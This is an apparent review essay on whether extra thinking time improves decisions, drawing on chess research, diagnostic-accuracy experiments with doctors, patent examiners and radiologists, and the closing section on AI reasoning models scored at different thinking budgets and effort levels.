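where δ is the rate at which true information builds up, *B* is a random wobble and α is its size. The player moves when *Z* reaches an upper or a lower limit. More time brings more information, which improves the choice. But positions with a large δ end early and usually end well, and so do occasions when the player happens to grasp the position quickly. In a version of the model where the player starts out unsure how far apart the moves are, work by the economist Drew Fudenberg and others shows that these two kinds of selection outweigh the added information, so slower decisions are worse on average.

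The second kind of selection explains an odd result in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, a study of amateurs' three-minute games. Players who spent longer on a move blundered more often, even compared with others facing the identical position. The choice of move may have been clear to players who recognised the position and close for those who did not.

Sunde and colleagues found that the share of best moves fell more steeply with thinking time when the position was complex or the top moves were close in value. They took this to suggest that longer thinking doesn't help in such positions, but under the model, selection could produce the same pattern even if every extra minute helped. The evidence for the steeper fall is also mixed, because the effects of complexity and of close top moves both changed sign when they measured the loss in pawns.

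### Giving the same players a longer clock

To measure the value of extra time, a researcher needs players to think longer for a reason unrelated to the position. In *A Check for Rational Inattention*, Howard (2023) used differences in the time control. He compared the same players at the same move number in three-minute and five-minute Lichess games from April 2017, excluding positions in which one side was already more than five pawns ahead.

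In the raw correlations, longer thinking again went with worse moves, by 0.038 pawns per extra second in three-minute games and 0.023 in five-minute games. But when players thought longer because they had more time on the clock, each extra second improved the move by 0.031 pawns. Players spent 1.7 seconds more per move in the five-minute games, so their moves improved by about 0.05 pawns each, or about two pawns over forty moves.

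The estimate rests on more than 9 million moves, so chance hardly affects it. But it assumes that the clock affects a move only through the time spent on that move. A player with five minutes can also think more during the opponent's turn, which would make time spent on the player's own turn look more productive than it is. Even so, the change of sign is strong evidence against the idea that amateurs generally spoil their moves by overthinking.

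### Spending time where it pays

A player with a fixed amount of time for the game gains most by spending it on positions where thinking leads to a better move. In *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025) measured the extent to which people do this in 12.49 million Lichess games from 2019, with clocks from one minute to half an hour.

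They had Stockfish choose a move in each position after looking one ply ahead, and again with a 15-ply search. The value of thinking is the gain from one to the other, with both moves judged by the deeper search:

value of thinking = U(move from deep search) − U(move from shallow search)

*U* is the chance of winning that corresponds to the engine's evaluation, ignoring the clocks. In one example, the shallow search picks a pawn capture with the queen, but the deep search finds that this lets the opponent force checkmate, so thinking is worth a great deal. In another, both searches pick the same rook move, so thinking adds nothing.

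Players at every time control thought longer when thinking could add more to their chance of winning. In ten-minute games, they spent about 6.7 seconds more on a move when thinking could add 40 percentage points than when it could add nothing. In one-minute games, the difference was 0.67 seconds. The extra time rose less than proportionally with the possible gain.

Stronger players matched their thinking time more closely to the value of thinking, but Russek and colleagues call this effect of skill modest. The effect could have arisen because the moves Stockfish picks in a shallow search resemble the first ideas of strong players more than those of weak ones. To check, they replaced the shallow search with a program trained to imitate weaker players and got a similar result.

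A player can't know in advance whether thinking will change the move. Russek and colleagues therefore also estimated the expected value of thinking, which is high when several moves look similar and their true values are uncertain. This predicted thinking times better than the actual value of thinking did. Even where the deep search confirmed the shallow choice, players took longer if the alternatives were uncertain. Judged by the deep search, that time couldn't improve the move, but it was sensible to spend it. Some of any extra time players are given will likewise go into checking first choices that were already right.

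Russek and colleagues show that players adjust their time in the right direction, but not whether they adjust it by the right amount, which Howard tested. If a player divides time perfectly, spending one more second on the current move should raise the chance of winning by as much as having one second less for later moves lowers it.

To estimate how much using a second lowers a player's chance of winning, he looked at how often players won with a given evaluation and given times on both clocks. To estimate the benefit of thinking for an extra second, he paired moves by the same player, at the same turn and with a similar evaluation, from two neighbouring time controls. The benefits below come from pairing each game with a shorter one, and they are upper estimates because the first extra seconds help more than later ones.

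| Time for the game | Benefit of one more second (percentage points) | Cost of one second (percentage points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 30 seconds | 2.78 | 4.27 |
| 1 minute | 1.07 | 1.66 |
| 3 minutes | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| 5 minutes | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| 10 minutes | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 15 minutes | 0.07 | 0.01 |

In 30-second and one-minute games, spending an extra second on a move improved that move, but players clearly lost more by not having that second later, so they were thinking too long. The five-minute result points in the same direction but isn't statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of tests. Howard roughly estimates that players in these three kinds of game spent 40% too long on each move.

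The excess came mainly from weaker players and from players already short of time. For the lowest-rated fifth in the fastest games, the harm from using a second was three to six times the estimated benefit. For the highest-rated fifth, Howard found no departure from the ideal at any time control. Russek and colleagues likewise found that as time ran down, people sped up less than a player who weighed the harm against the benefit would.

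When a player is running out of time (at 10 seconds in a one-minute game), Lichess beeps and turns the clock red. After the beep, players moved faster and made mistakes about 0.37 pawns larger. Howard argues that the faster play probably raised their chances of winning, because they had been spending too long on each move, though he can't rule out that some then rushed too much. A person can therefore do better with the same total time by dividing it better, even if some individual decisions get worse.

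However, dividing time better closes little of the gap in skill. Howard found that players in the lowest-rated fifth made larger mistakes in 15-minute games than players in the highest-rated fifth made in 30-second games, despite having thirty times as long on the clock. The groups differ in knowledge and practice, so the weaker players probably wouldn't have caught their remaining errors with a few more seconds a move.

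### What predicts a blunder

*Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* uses only chess endings with at most six pieces, where databases give the exact result. In other positions, engines can misjudge, so it is hard to be certain that a move was a mistake. The paper counts a move as a blunder if it turns a won position into a draw or a loss, or a drawn one into a loss. The data contain 24.6 million decisions by amateurs on an internet server, from positions that weren't already lost, and 880,000 from tournaments of the world's best players.

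The researchers measured the danger of a position with a single number, the share of legal moves that are blunders. If 12 of 20 moves throw away the result, the danger β is 0.6, which is also how often someone choosing at random would blunder. A simple formula roughly fits how often people do:

blunder rate = β / (c − (c − 1)β)

Here *c* is how many times more likely a player is to pick a given sound move than a given blunder. It was about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the leading players. At a danger of 0.5, the formula gives a blunder rate of 6% for amateurs and 1% for leading players. At 0.9, the rates are 38% for amateurs and 8% for leading players.

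In the amateur games, raising the danger by 0.2 increased blunders more than lowering the player's rating by 600 points did. Danger also outweighed the time remaining. Players rated in the 1500s blundered more in positions whose danger was 0.2 higher, even when they had over a minute left instead of 8 to 12 seconds. Even players rated 1200 with 5 to 8 seconds left blundered less at a danger of 0.4 than players rated 1800 with 42 to 58 seconds left did at 0.8.

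When the researchers trained programs to forecast blunders, difficulty also predicted them better than skill or time did. But how well a factor predicts depends on how much it varies in the data. Difficulty varied across almost its whole range, while the time data all came from three-minute games. The blunder rate barely changed once a player had more than about 10 seconds left, but we can't tell from these games what effect an hour would have had. Players also can't swap the position in front of them for an easier one, so even if difficulty is the best predictor of mistakes, changing another factor may do more to prevent them.

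When players had more time left on the clock, the blunder rate fell proportionally more for stronger players, and proportionally less in more dangerous positions. Stronger players therefore seemed to make better use of extra seconds, at least in simple endings. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that experts see the answer at once and amateurs need time to work it out. As with the grandmasters, though, the players' earlier decisions determined how much time they had left, so these results are correlations and not measured effects of time.

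In several common positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. They had a forced win and could do no worse than draw, so they weren't deliberately taking a risk to get a better result later. The study doesn't explain these cases, but experience may have led stronger players to a natural move that was wrong in those positions.

### First ideas and second thoughts

Experiments with chess problems can reveal the move a person would have played without further thought, which game records leave out. In *The Role of Intuition and Deliberative Thinking in Experts' Superior Tactical Decision-Making*, Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues (2012) gave stronger and weaker players problems with a clear best move. They used a chess program to compare the move each player preferred at the start with the one they chose at the end.

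Both stronger and weaker players chose better moves after deliberating, on easy, medium and hard problems. Each person was compared with themselves on the same problem, so the result avoids the selection effects that distort the raw correlations. Russek and colleagues list the study among several in which both experts and novices tended to make better moves with more time. The result also counts against explaining experts' good moves by recognition alone, since the stronger players still gained by checking their first ideas.

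The gain from deliberation may be larger in chess problems than in ordinary play. Someone solving a problem knows there is something to find, and so has a reason to reject a plausible first move, while a player in a game isn't told whether the position contains a winning combination. The first move a player considers may also be a starting point for analysis rather than the move they would play if they had to decide at once. That would make first choices look worse than real snap decisions and exaggerate the value of deliberation.

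Extra time most reliably removes errors in which a tempting move fails because of a reply the player hasn't yet considered, like the queen capturing a pawn in Russek and colleagues' example. It helps less when the player keeps examining the wrong part of the problem. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) studied this in *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones*, asking players to find the shortest win in positions with two winning solutions. One was a five-move "smothered mate", a pattern familiar to every experienced player, in which a knight checkmates a king hemmed in by its own pieces. The other was less familiar and took only three moves.

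Players who noticed the familiar solution often failed to find the shorter one, even though they still had time and were still trying. They said they were looking for a better solution, but eye-movement recordings showed that they kept looking at the squares that mattered for the one they already had. Psychologists call this influence of a first idea on later search the Einstellung effect, after the German word for a mental set.

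When the researchers changed the position so that the smothered mate no longer worked, players of similar strength found the three-move win, so it was within their ability. *Inflexibility of Experts* (2008), a related paper by the same team, estimated that the familiar solution lowered experts' performance to that of players about three standard deviations weaker. The strongest players were the least affected, which suggests that greater expertise helps people escape their habits as well as form them.

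In the stopping model, each extra minute brings new evidence about both moves. A fixated player mostly spends the extra time going over old evidence, so confidence in the first idea can grow without the choice improving. More time could still help if it led the player to give up the first idea and start again, but extra time alone doesn't make that happen. In Bilalić and colleagues' experiment, players who kept searching stayed with their first idea until a small change to the board removed that solution.

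## Time pressure in medicine and other expert work

A doctor who makes a wrong diagnosis may never hear about it, and nobody can grade a diagnosis the way Stockfish grades a move. Most researchers therefore use written cases with a known diagnosis and count how many a doctor gets right. Some have asked doctors to hurry or to be careful, some have set a deadline, and some have made doctors review their first diagnosis step by step. Outside the laboratory, the US patent office gives its examiners fewer hours per application as they rise in rank. The findings look contradictory when lumped together because a request to hurry, a deadline and a method of checking are very different treatments.

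### Asking doctors to hurry or take care

In *The etiology of diagnostic errors*, Norman, Sherbino and colleagues (2014) tested 204 residents (doctors in specialist training) at three Canadian medical schools on 20 cases in internal medicine. They told one group in 2010 to be as quick as possible without making mistakes, and another in 2011 to be careful, thorough and reflective. The quick group took 69 seconds per case and got 44.5% right. The careful group took 89 seconds and got 45.0% right, a difference that could easily be chance.

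These two groups came from different years, so they may have differed in ability as well as in their instructions. Monteiro, Sherbino and colleagues (2015), in *Disrupting diagnostic reasoning*, avoided this problem by randomly assigning 152 residents and 46 emergency physicians to fast or slow instructions. The fast group took 55 seconds per case and the slow group 73, and again accuracy did not differ significantly. Interruptions added about 8 seconds to a case but did not affect accuracy either.

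Experience made a large difference in the same experiment. The emergency physicians got 71% of the cases right, spending 54 seconds on each, while the residents got 43% right and spent 65 seconds. Nothing in these experiments suggests that residents could close this gap of 28 percentage points by reading the cases more slowly.

*Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* (2020) describes a trial in which trainees and senior doctors tried to slow down on cases designed to mislead them. This didn't make them more accurate either. Many writers on medical error had expected slowing down to help, because they believed that most wrong diagnoses come from fast, intuitive thinking and that slower analysis catches them. In *Dual process models of clinical reasoning*, Norman, Pelaccia and colleagues argue that diagnosis depends mainly on knowledge, because a doctor who knows the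 disease often recognises it at once, while one who doesn't know it gains little from analysing the case for longer.

The instruction experiments are evidence against simply advising people to slow down, but they are a weak test of whether more time improves decisions. The slow groups spent only 18 to 20 seconds more per case, and they may have spent some of that rereading. An engine tester who gave one side 30% more time would need thousands of games to measure the gain.

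How long doctors choose to spend on a case can't show whether extra time helps. In the experiment by Norman and colleagues, wrong diagnoses took 17 seconds longer than right ones. Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2021) also found that residents reached correct diagnoses faster, in *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy among internal medicine residents*. The stopping model of chess decisions predicts this pattern even if every extra second helps, because doctors spend longest on the cases they find hard. An eye-tracking experiment, *Selective processing of clinical information related to correct and incorrect diagnoses* (2024), fits this explanation. Residents took longer when a case came with a wrong suggested diagnosis, but their times did not differ significantly between cases they got right and those they got wrong.

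### Making doctors hurry

*The Influence of Time Pressure on Diagnostic Accuracy among Medical Residents* (ALQahtani, 2021) reports three experiments that put much more pressure on doctors. In each, senior internal medicine residents in Riyadh diagnosed eight written cases. After every case, the residents under pressure saw one bar for the work left and another for the time left. The bars showed them behind schedule however fast they worked, although there was no real deadline. In the second and third experiments, they also read messages urging them to speed up. The accuracy scores below give half credit for partly correct diagnoses.

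| Residents and cases | Seconds per case, under pressure | Seconds per case, no pressure | Accuracy, under pressure | Accuracy, no pressure |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 37 residents, straightforward cases | 97 | 108 | 80% | 81% |
| 37 residents, complex cases | 191 | 205 | 25% | 26% |
| 42 residents (published 2016) | 96 | 152 | 33% | 51% |
| 75 residents (published 2018) | 86 | 182 | 44% | 53% |

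In the first experiment, the bars alone barely made anyone work faster, so it can't show much about the effect of time. In the second, time pressure cut the time per case by 37%, and the hurried residents made 37% more errors than the others. In the third, it cut the time per case by 53%, and the hurried residents made about 19% more errors.

ALQahtani offers several reasons why she found an effect and the Canadian researchers did not. Her instructions mentioned speed six times and accuracy once, while Norman and colleagues stressed accuracy twice, even to the quick group. The Canadian cases may also have been too hard for extra time to help. When she kept only the four hardest of the eight cases from her 2016 experiment, the difference in accuracy was no longer significant. It was also not significant among the more experienced half of the residents. She concludes that time pressure is most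 harmful when the case is moderately difficult and the doctor is moderately experienced.

That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The result for the hardest cases just missed significance (p = 0.08), and an analysis that uses only half the cases can easily fail to detect a real effect. The comparison of experienced residents included only about 21 people. ALQahtani chose both comparisons after seeing the main result, and she did not test directly whether the effect of pressure differed between hard and easy cases or between more and less experienced residents.

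It is unclear whether the residents made errors because they had less time or because the messages upset them. In the third experiment, those under pressure rated their stress at 5.8 on a nine-point scale, against 4.7 for the others. They also recalled fewer plausible alternatives to their chosen diagnosis, 0.37 per case against 0.51. ALQahtani concludes that pressure harms accuracy both by raising stress and by reducing the number of alternatives considered. But she left accuracy out of her statistical model because she had measured it before the other two, so the model can't show that either one caused the errors. It showed no significant link between stress and the number of alternatives, which suggests that the hurried residents considered fewer diagnoses for some reason other than stress.

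Hooftman, Olson and colleagues (2024), in *Time pressure in diagnosing written clinical cases*, separated the two explanations by independently varying the time limit (generous or tight) and whether residents believed they had enough time. The tight limit lowered accuracy. Believing that time was short made residents feel more pressured and less confident, but did not measurably change their accuracy. This is better evidence than ALQahtani's that lost time, and not just anxiety, lowers diagnostic accuracy.

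### Going back over a diagnosis

Extra time can help doctors only if they use it for something that could change the diagnosis. In Hamilton, Ontario, 47 residents diagnosed 16 cases quickly and then had a chance to reconsider each one. They averaged 97 seconds per case on the first pass and only 17 on the second. They changed 8% of their diagnoses, which raised the average score from 1.20 to 1.22 out of 2.

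The residents had some idea of where they had gone wrong. The diagnoses they changed had averaged 0.64 before the change, about half the average for those they left alone, and averaged 0.90 afterwards. But they changed only 18% of the completely wrong diagnoses. People who can't tell which of their answers are wrong will leave most of the wrong ones unchanged, however much time they have left.

Sílvia Mamede, Henk Schmidt and colleagues developed a stricter procedure called deliberate reflection. The doctor rereads the case, writes down its findings and marks those that do not fit the first diagnosis. The doctor then lists other possible diagnoses, checks the evidence for and against each, and decides whether to change the answer. Making the doctor look for evidence against the first diagnosis is meant to prevent the kind of fixation seen in the chess players who kept returning to the same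 squares because of the smothered mate.

The benefit of careful analysis depends on the case and the doctor. In one experiment, residents who analysed cases carefully did better on complex cases than those who answered at once, but no better on simple ones. For medical students, analysis helped on simple cases but not on complex ones. This is probably because the residents already recognised the simple diseases, while the students knew too little about the complex ones for analysis to help. Extra thought helped when the doctor knew the disease but had not yet thought of it or had dismissed it too soon.

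Reflection has also helped when researchers set out to mislead doctors. Mamede and colleagues showed residents one disease, then gave them similar-looking cases of another. Many residents gave the diagnosis they had just seen, and structured reflection corrected some of these mistakes. *From Classroom to Clinic*, a 2025 review of orthopaedic training, describes a trial in which 79 residents received a referral diagnosis with each case. Reflection reduced their acceptance of misleading referrals from 25.9% to 17.6%. It also raised accuracy from 49.1% to 62.0% when the referral was right, so it did more than make residents distrust referrals.

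Reviews of this work broadly agree that reflection helps modestly. Lambe, O'Reilly and Kelly (2016), in *Dual-process cognitive interventions to enhance diagnostic reasoning*, found that guided reflection was one of two methods that consistently helped. A later meta-analysis put the effect of guided reflection at 0.38, with a 95% range from 0.23 to 0.52. On this scale, researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. Staal, Hooftman and Gunput (2022), in *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting*, pooled 26 studies of reasoning aids more generally and estimated small improvements.

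These averages combine the effect of extra time with other effects. Doctors who reflect also get a second look at the case and a list of steps to follow, and in two of the studies with large gains they received new clinical information as well. In another large experiment, students, residents and senior doctors were told either to trust a sense of familiarity or to search systematically for other diagnoses. The search made no overall difference, perhaps because the instructions did not require anyone to look for findings that supported the alternatives. The specific steps may therefore matter as much as the extra time.

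Reflection is also slow. In one experiment, doctors needed two hours for 16 cases, although they used the full reflection procedure on only half of them, and they were no more accurate on that half overall. A doctor who could pick out the cases that need reflection would get most of the benefit in much less time. Mamede and colleagues once raised residents' accuracy just by warning them that the cases were difficult, but couldn't repeat the result with new cases.

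### Patent examiners with fewer hours

Patent examiners decide whether an invention is new and different enough from earlier ones to deserve a patent. They spend an average of 19 hours on each application, according to Frakes and Wasserman, much of it searching for earlier inventions. The patent office sets the time allowed based on the difficulty of the field and the examiner's pay grade. Each promotion cuts this time by roughly 10% to 15%, according to Wasserman's *Responses to Questions for the Record*, written for the US Senate. An examiner at the top of the scale has about half as long as one at the bottom.

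Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed individual examiners through these promotions. Comparing examiners with their own earlier work controls for lasting differences in how strict they are. After a promotion, examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them, and the additional patents were below average in quality.

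IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019) reports the size of the effect in 1.4 million applications, where examiners at grade 14 had a grant rate 29% higher than those at grade 7. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that doubling everyone's time would lower the office's overall grant rate by 19 percentage points. This estimate is the closest this part of the literature comes to a gain per doubling, but it extrapolates beyond the data for junior examiners, who would get far more time than any examiner in the study had.

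Rushed patent examiners err toward granting patents because an application counts as valid unless they find a reason to reject it, and finding reasons takes time. A doctor choosing among dozens of diseases has no such default answer, so a rushed doctor's mistakes can go in any direction.

A lower grant rate does not by itself show that decisions are better, so Frakes and Wasserman's conclusion that the rushed examiners grant invalid patents assumes that examiners with enough time usually decide correctly. The low quality of the additional patents supports this assumption. If examiners with fewer hours had only dropped fussy objections, they would have let good patents through as well. But this evidence does not show how many of the additional patents a court would strike down.

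Examiners also gain experience as they are promoted, along with more authority to approve their own decisions, and both could make them more willing to grant patents. In a comment to the patent office, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) warn that the effects of experience and promotion are very hard to separate, especially in the lower grades, where most examiners stay only briefly. They therefore divide each grade into two-year steps in their comparison. Experience should raise the grant rate gradually within a grade, whereas a cut in hours should raise it abruptly at promotion.

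### Radiologists and family doctors

In *The Effect of Faster Reporting Speed for Imaging Studies on the Number of Misses and Interpretation Errors* (2015), Sokolovskaya and colleagues had five radiologists read CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis at normal speed and at about twice that speed. The rate of major misses rose from 10% at normal speed to about 27% at the faster speed. This was a small pilot study, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain.

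The larger effect makes sense if radiologists, like patent examiners, spend much of their time searching. A CT scan consists of many images, and a radiologist who hurries past the one showing a tumour will not diagnose it. A written case fits on a screen, and even a hurried resident has usually seen all the findings, so the remaining errors depend more on how the resident interprets them.

In ordinary practice, an extra minute can make very little difference. Neprash and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Primary Care Visit Length With Potentially Inappropriate Prescribing*, analysed about 8 million visits to American family doctors. More than half of the visits for colds and similar infections ended with an antibiotic that the patient should not have received. That rate was 0.11 percentage points lower for each additional minute, or about one point lower for ten minutes. Doctors partly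 choose how long a visit lasts, so this is a correlation, not a measured effect of time. The small difference suggests that most of these prescriptions had causes other than a lack of time, since doctors generally already know that antibiotics don't cure colds.

### The case for fast judgment

The psychologist Gary Klein, who co-wrote the 1988 blitz study, became the best-known defender of fast expert judgment through his work with fire commanders. He and his colleagues interviewed experienced commanders about difficult fires and found that they had usually considered only one course of action, though the researchers had expected them to compare at least two. The commanders recognised the kind of fire, and a suitable action came to mind. They then imagined carrying it out, changed it if they saw a problem, and moved on to another only if they couldn't make the first one work.

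In one of Klein's best-known cases, a lieutenant led his crew into a house to fight what seemed to be a kitchen fire. The fire did not respond to water as it should have, and the living room was too hot and too quiet. He noticed that the fire didn't fit any pattern he knew, and he ordered everyone out before he could explain why. The floor collapsed soon afterwards because the main fire was in the basement.

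Klein sees this skill as a sound way to decide, not a poor substitute for analysis. The fire grows while a commander lists and scores the options, and the first workable plan from someone with twenty years of experience is usually good enough. But the evidence comes from interviews after the event. It shows how commanders decide and that many of their decisions worked, but not how much better they would have done with another ten minutes if the fire had not grown in that time.

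Daniel Kahneman, who had spent his career studying the errors of intuition, worked with Klein for several years to find out where they disagreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) reported that they disagreed much less than they had expected. They agreed that intuition can be trusted only if the environment is regular enough for the available signs to predict what will happen, and the person has had long practice with quick and clear feedback. Fires and chess positions are regular enough. Long-range political forecasting and picking individual shares mostly don't offer that regularity, so experienced people may do no better at them than beginners. They also agreed that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the two conditions hold.

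Medical specialties differ in how much feedback doctors get on their decisions. Kahneman pointed out that anaesthetists soon see the effects of what they do, while radiologists rarely learn about a tumour they missed. Radiologists therefore have less chance to improve their quick impressions, even though the signs they look for may be as regular as those anaesthetists rely on.

We can use the two conditions to judge when to trust a quick decision, but not how much more time would improve it. Chess meets both conditions about as well as any activity can, yet players still choose much better moves at classical speeds than in blitz. Someone predicting an election ten years away, however, can think for a month without learning anything that settles the question. Extra time helps most when experts can work out the answer from their knowledge and the available evidence but didn't see it at first.

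### Lack of time or lack of knowledge

Some errors in these studies clearly came from lack of time rather than lack of knowledge. Hurried radiologists missed things they would have seen at normal speed, and patent examiners, given fewer hours after a promotion, let through weak applications they would probably have rejected before. ALQahtani's hurried residents considered fewer alternatives.

Other errors persisted however much time the researchers gave. In ALQahtani's first experiment, residents spent about twice as long on the complex cases as on the straightforward ones, but got only a quarter of the complex ones right. Only one resident recognised a case of septic shock caused by pneumonia, although all were near the end of their training. In the error model of a fixed mind, these mistakes belong to the built-in part, which thinking longer does not reduce, though a colleague, a textbook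 or a further test might.

How the balance shifts as time increases is unknown, because nearly all of these experiments compare only two amounts of time. It is possible to turn the three that report both times and both scores, and that actually changed how fast the residents worked, into a rough gain per doubling:

| Experiment | Doublings of time | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) | Gain per doubling | Approximate 95% range |
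|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Norman and colleagues | 0.37 | 0.5 | 1 | −7 to 10 |
| ALQahtani, 42 residents | 0.66 | 18 | 27 | 7 to 47 |
| ALQahtani, 75 residents | 1.09 | 9 | 8 | 1 to 15 |

The ranges overlap between about 7 and 10 points per doubling, so the apparent conflict between the Canadian and Saudi results may be mostly noise. The ranges are based on the published spreads of scores, except for the first, which was calculated as if every diagnosis were independent and may be too narrow. The time in each row includes reading the case. If a resident needs 50 seconds to read it, going from 69 to 89 seconds doubles the time left for thinking.

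Even with precise figures, each of these experiments would give only one point on a curve, and the points would come from different doctors and different cases. An experiment with chest X-rays and electrocardiograms used four viewing times, but the longest was 20 seconds. By comparison, the fastgm series for Komodo covers eight doublings of thinking time with the same engine, and Regan's estimates for human chess cover nearly five. A comparable experiment on professionals would have to give similar people the same kind of problem with time limits of five minutes, ten, twenty and so on up to several hours. Tests of human experts on AI engineering tasks come closest to that.

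## AI reasoning systems given larger thinking budgets

Language models are easier to test this way than doctors. A model can attempt the same problem hundreds of times with different amounts of thinking, and nothing carries over between attempts. Its weights (the numbers that store what it learned in training) stay the same however long it works, so it fits the definition of a fixed mind. Developers also sell the same model at several thinking budgets, and outside testers publish scores at different settings.

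### How a model with fixed weights thinks longer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so it can think longer by writing more before it answers. Each token can build on earlier ones, so a longer chain of reasoning allows more steps in sequence, much as a chess engine searches deeper. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a simple way to control the length of this reasoning, called budget forcing. To shorten it, the researchers insert the marker that ends the reasoning, which makes the model give its best answer so far. To lengthen it, they replace that marker with the word "Wait" whenever the model is about to produce it, to prompt the model to recheck its work. Commercial models usually offer named effort levels instead, such as "low", "high" and "max".

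The model can also make many attempts at once. The system can then choose the most common answer if the answers are numbers, or use a checker to test each one if they are proofs or computer programs. Like chess engines that vote on a move, the attempts run in parallel without sharing information, so with enough processors they take no longer than a single attempt.

If the model tries to improve its last answer, the attempts become serial again. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of feedback-guided cycle a refinement loop and describes it as the defining theme of 2025 work on the ARC puzzles.

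A model can also work for hours as an agent, running programs, reading the results and deciding what to do next. This work is mostly serial because each step depends on the one before, although some agents can delegate parts of it to others. The model's weights don't change, but a longer run gives it more time to think and lets it learn things from experiments that it would not have learned by thinking alone.

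### Scores at several budgets

The first widely discussed results came in 2024 from the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI systems on puzzles that ordinary people can solve. In the original puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, the model is given a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. ARC Prize found that OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, solved 21% of the public puzzles at 4.2 minutes each, while the older GPT-4o solved 9% at 0.3 minutes each. But Anthropic's Claude 3.5 also solved 21% at 0.3 minutes each, so comparing different models can't show what the extra time achieved.

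A preview of OpenAI's o3 allowed a cleaner comparison in late 2024. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), it scored 76% at an estimated $200 per puzzle and 88% at an estimated $20,000. It therefore gained 12 percentage points from a hundredfold increase in cost, an average of 6 points per tenfold increase or 1.8 per doubling.

Among more recent models, the highest settings often add little:

| Model and test | Lower setting | Higher setting | Gain |
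|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5, ARC-AGI-1 | 97.5% (high) | 97.5% (max) | 0 points |
| Claude Opus 5, ARC-AGI-2 | 88.3% (high) | 90.4% (max) | 2.1 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Agents' Last Exam | 51.9 (medium) | 53.6 (best reported) | 1.7 points |
| Claude Opus 5, AA-Briefcase | 1606 Elo (high) | 1720 Elo (max) | 114 Elo |

All four results date from 2026. The first two come from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5*. The third is OpenAI's report of its model's scores on Agents' Last Exam, an outside test of long professional tasks in 55 fields. The last comes from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5*, which rates models on office-type knowledge work. An effort label doesn't specify how much longer the model thinks, so the gain per doubling of thinking time can't be calculated from these figures.

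The puzzle-by-puzzle results for Opus 5 also show how much luck affects a single run. It solved 8 of the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles only at the max setting and 3 only at the high setting. If the two settings were equally good, chance would still produce a split at least that uneven more than one time in five.

Some curves flatten because models already solve nearly all the problems on the test. As of 20 November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* page listed ten entries from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with scores of exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. A model that already scores 98% can't show much benefit from thinking longer on this test, just as a chess engine can't win more games when its opponent already manages to draw.

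### Six effort levels on unfamiliar games

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a fuller set of results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026. In ARC-AGI-3, a model plays simple games without instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. The report lists the score and total cost at six effort levels in two setups. In the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it writes. In the other, it also keeps its earlier reasoning, which the system condenses when it gets too long.

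| Effort | Score, notes only | Cost | Score, reasoning kept | Cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

With notes only, the score rose by 16 points from medium to high effort, but by only 4.5 and 3.4 points at the next two steps. This fits the typical pattern described in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, where scores level off as models think longer. The low setting scored half as much as no reasoning, and ARC Prize does not explain why.

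The total cost fell by 46% between the medium and max settings, although a higher setting should make the model think more at each move. Better planning probably avoided enough wasted moves to offset the cost of the extra thinking. Someone who plotted score against money spent would therefore conclude that spending less improves play.

Keeping earlier reasoning made a much bigger difference than raising the effort level. Astra scored 96.7% with reasoning effort switched off when it kept its earlier reasoning, compared with 62.7% at maximum effort when it didn't. Across the games it solved both ways at the same effort level, it used 49% fewer tokens when it kept its earlier reasoning.

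OpenAI had reported a similar effect in July for GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as many output tokens. Under the standard conditions, the system deleted the model's previous reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again before every action. A large token count can therefore come from repeating the same short reasoning hundreds of times, as well as from one long line of thought. OpenAI has an interest in making its own settings look good, but ARC Prize's results for Astra support its finding.

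### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Thinking longer can also make a model's answers worse. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks to find such cases. In the simplest, the model has to count two fruits, an apple and an orange, in a question that also contains up to five irrelevant pieces of maths or computer code.

Claude Opus 4 got nearly all of these questions right with little or no reasoning. When the researchers asked it to think longer, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with maths distractions and to about 80% with code. In its written reasoning, it tried to use everything in the question. It considered the simple answer, then went back to the distractions. Chess players who had seen the smothered mate likewise kept returning to the same squares.

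OpenAI's o-series models mostly ignored the distractions, but could treat a trivial question as hard if it resembled a famous paradox. In those cases, adding more distractions helped o3, perhaps because they made the paradox harder to recognise. When predicting grades, some models switched from a sensible predictor to an irrelevant one as they reasoned, and giving them a few worked examples largely corrected this.

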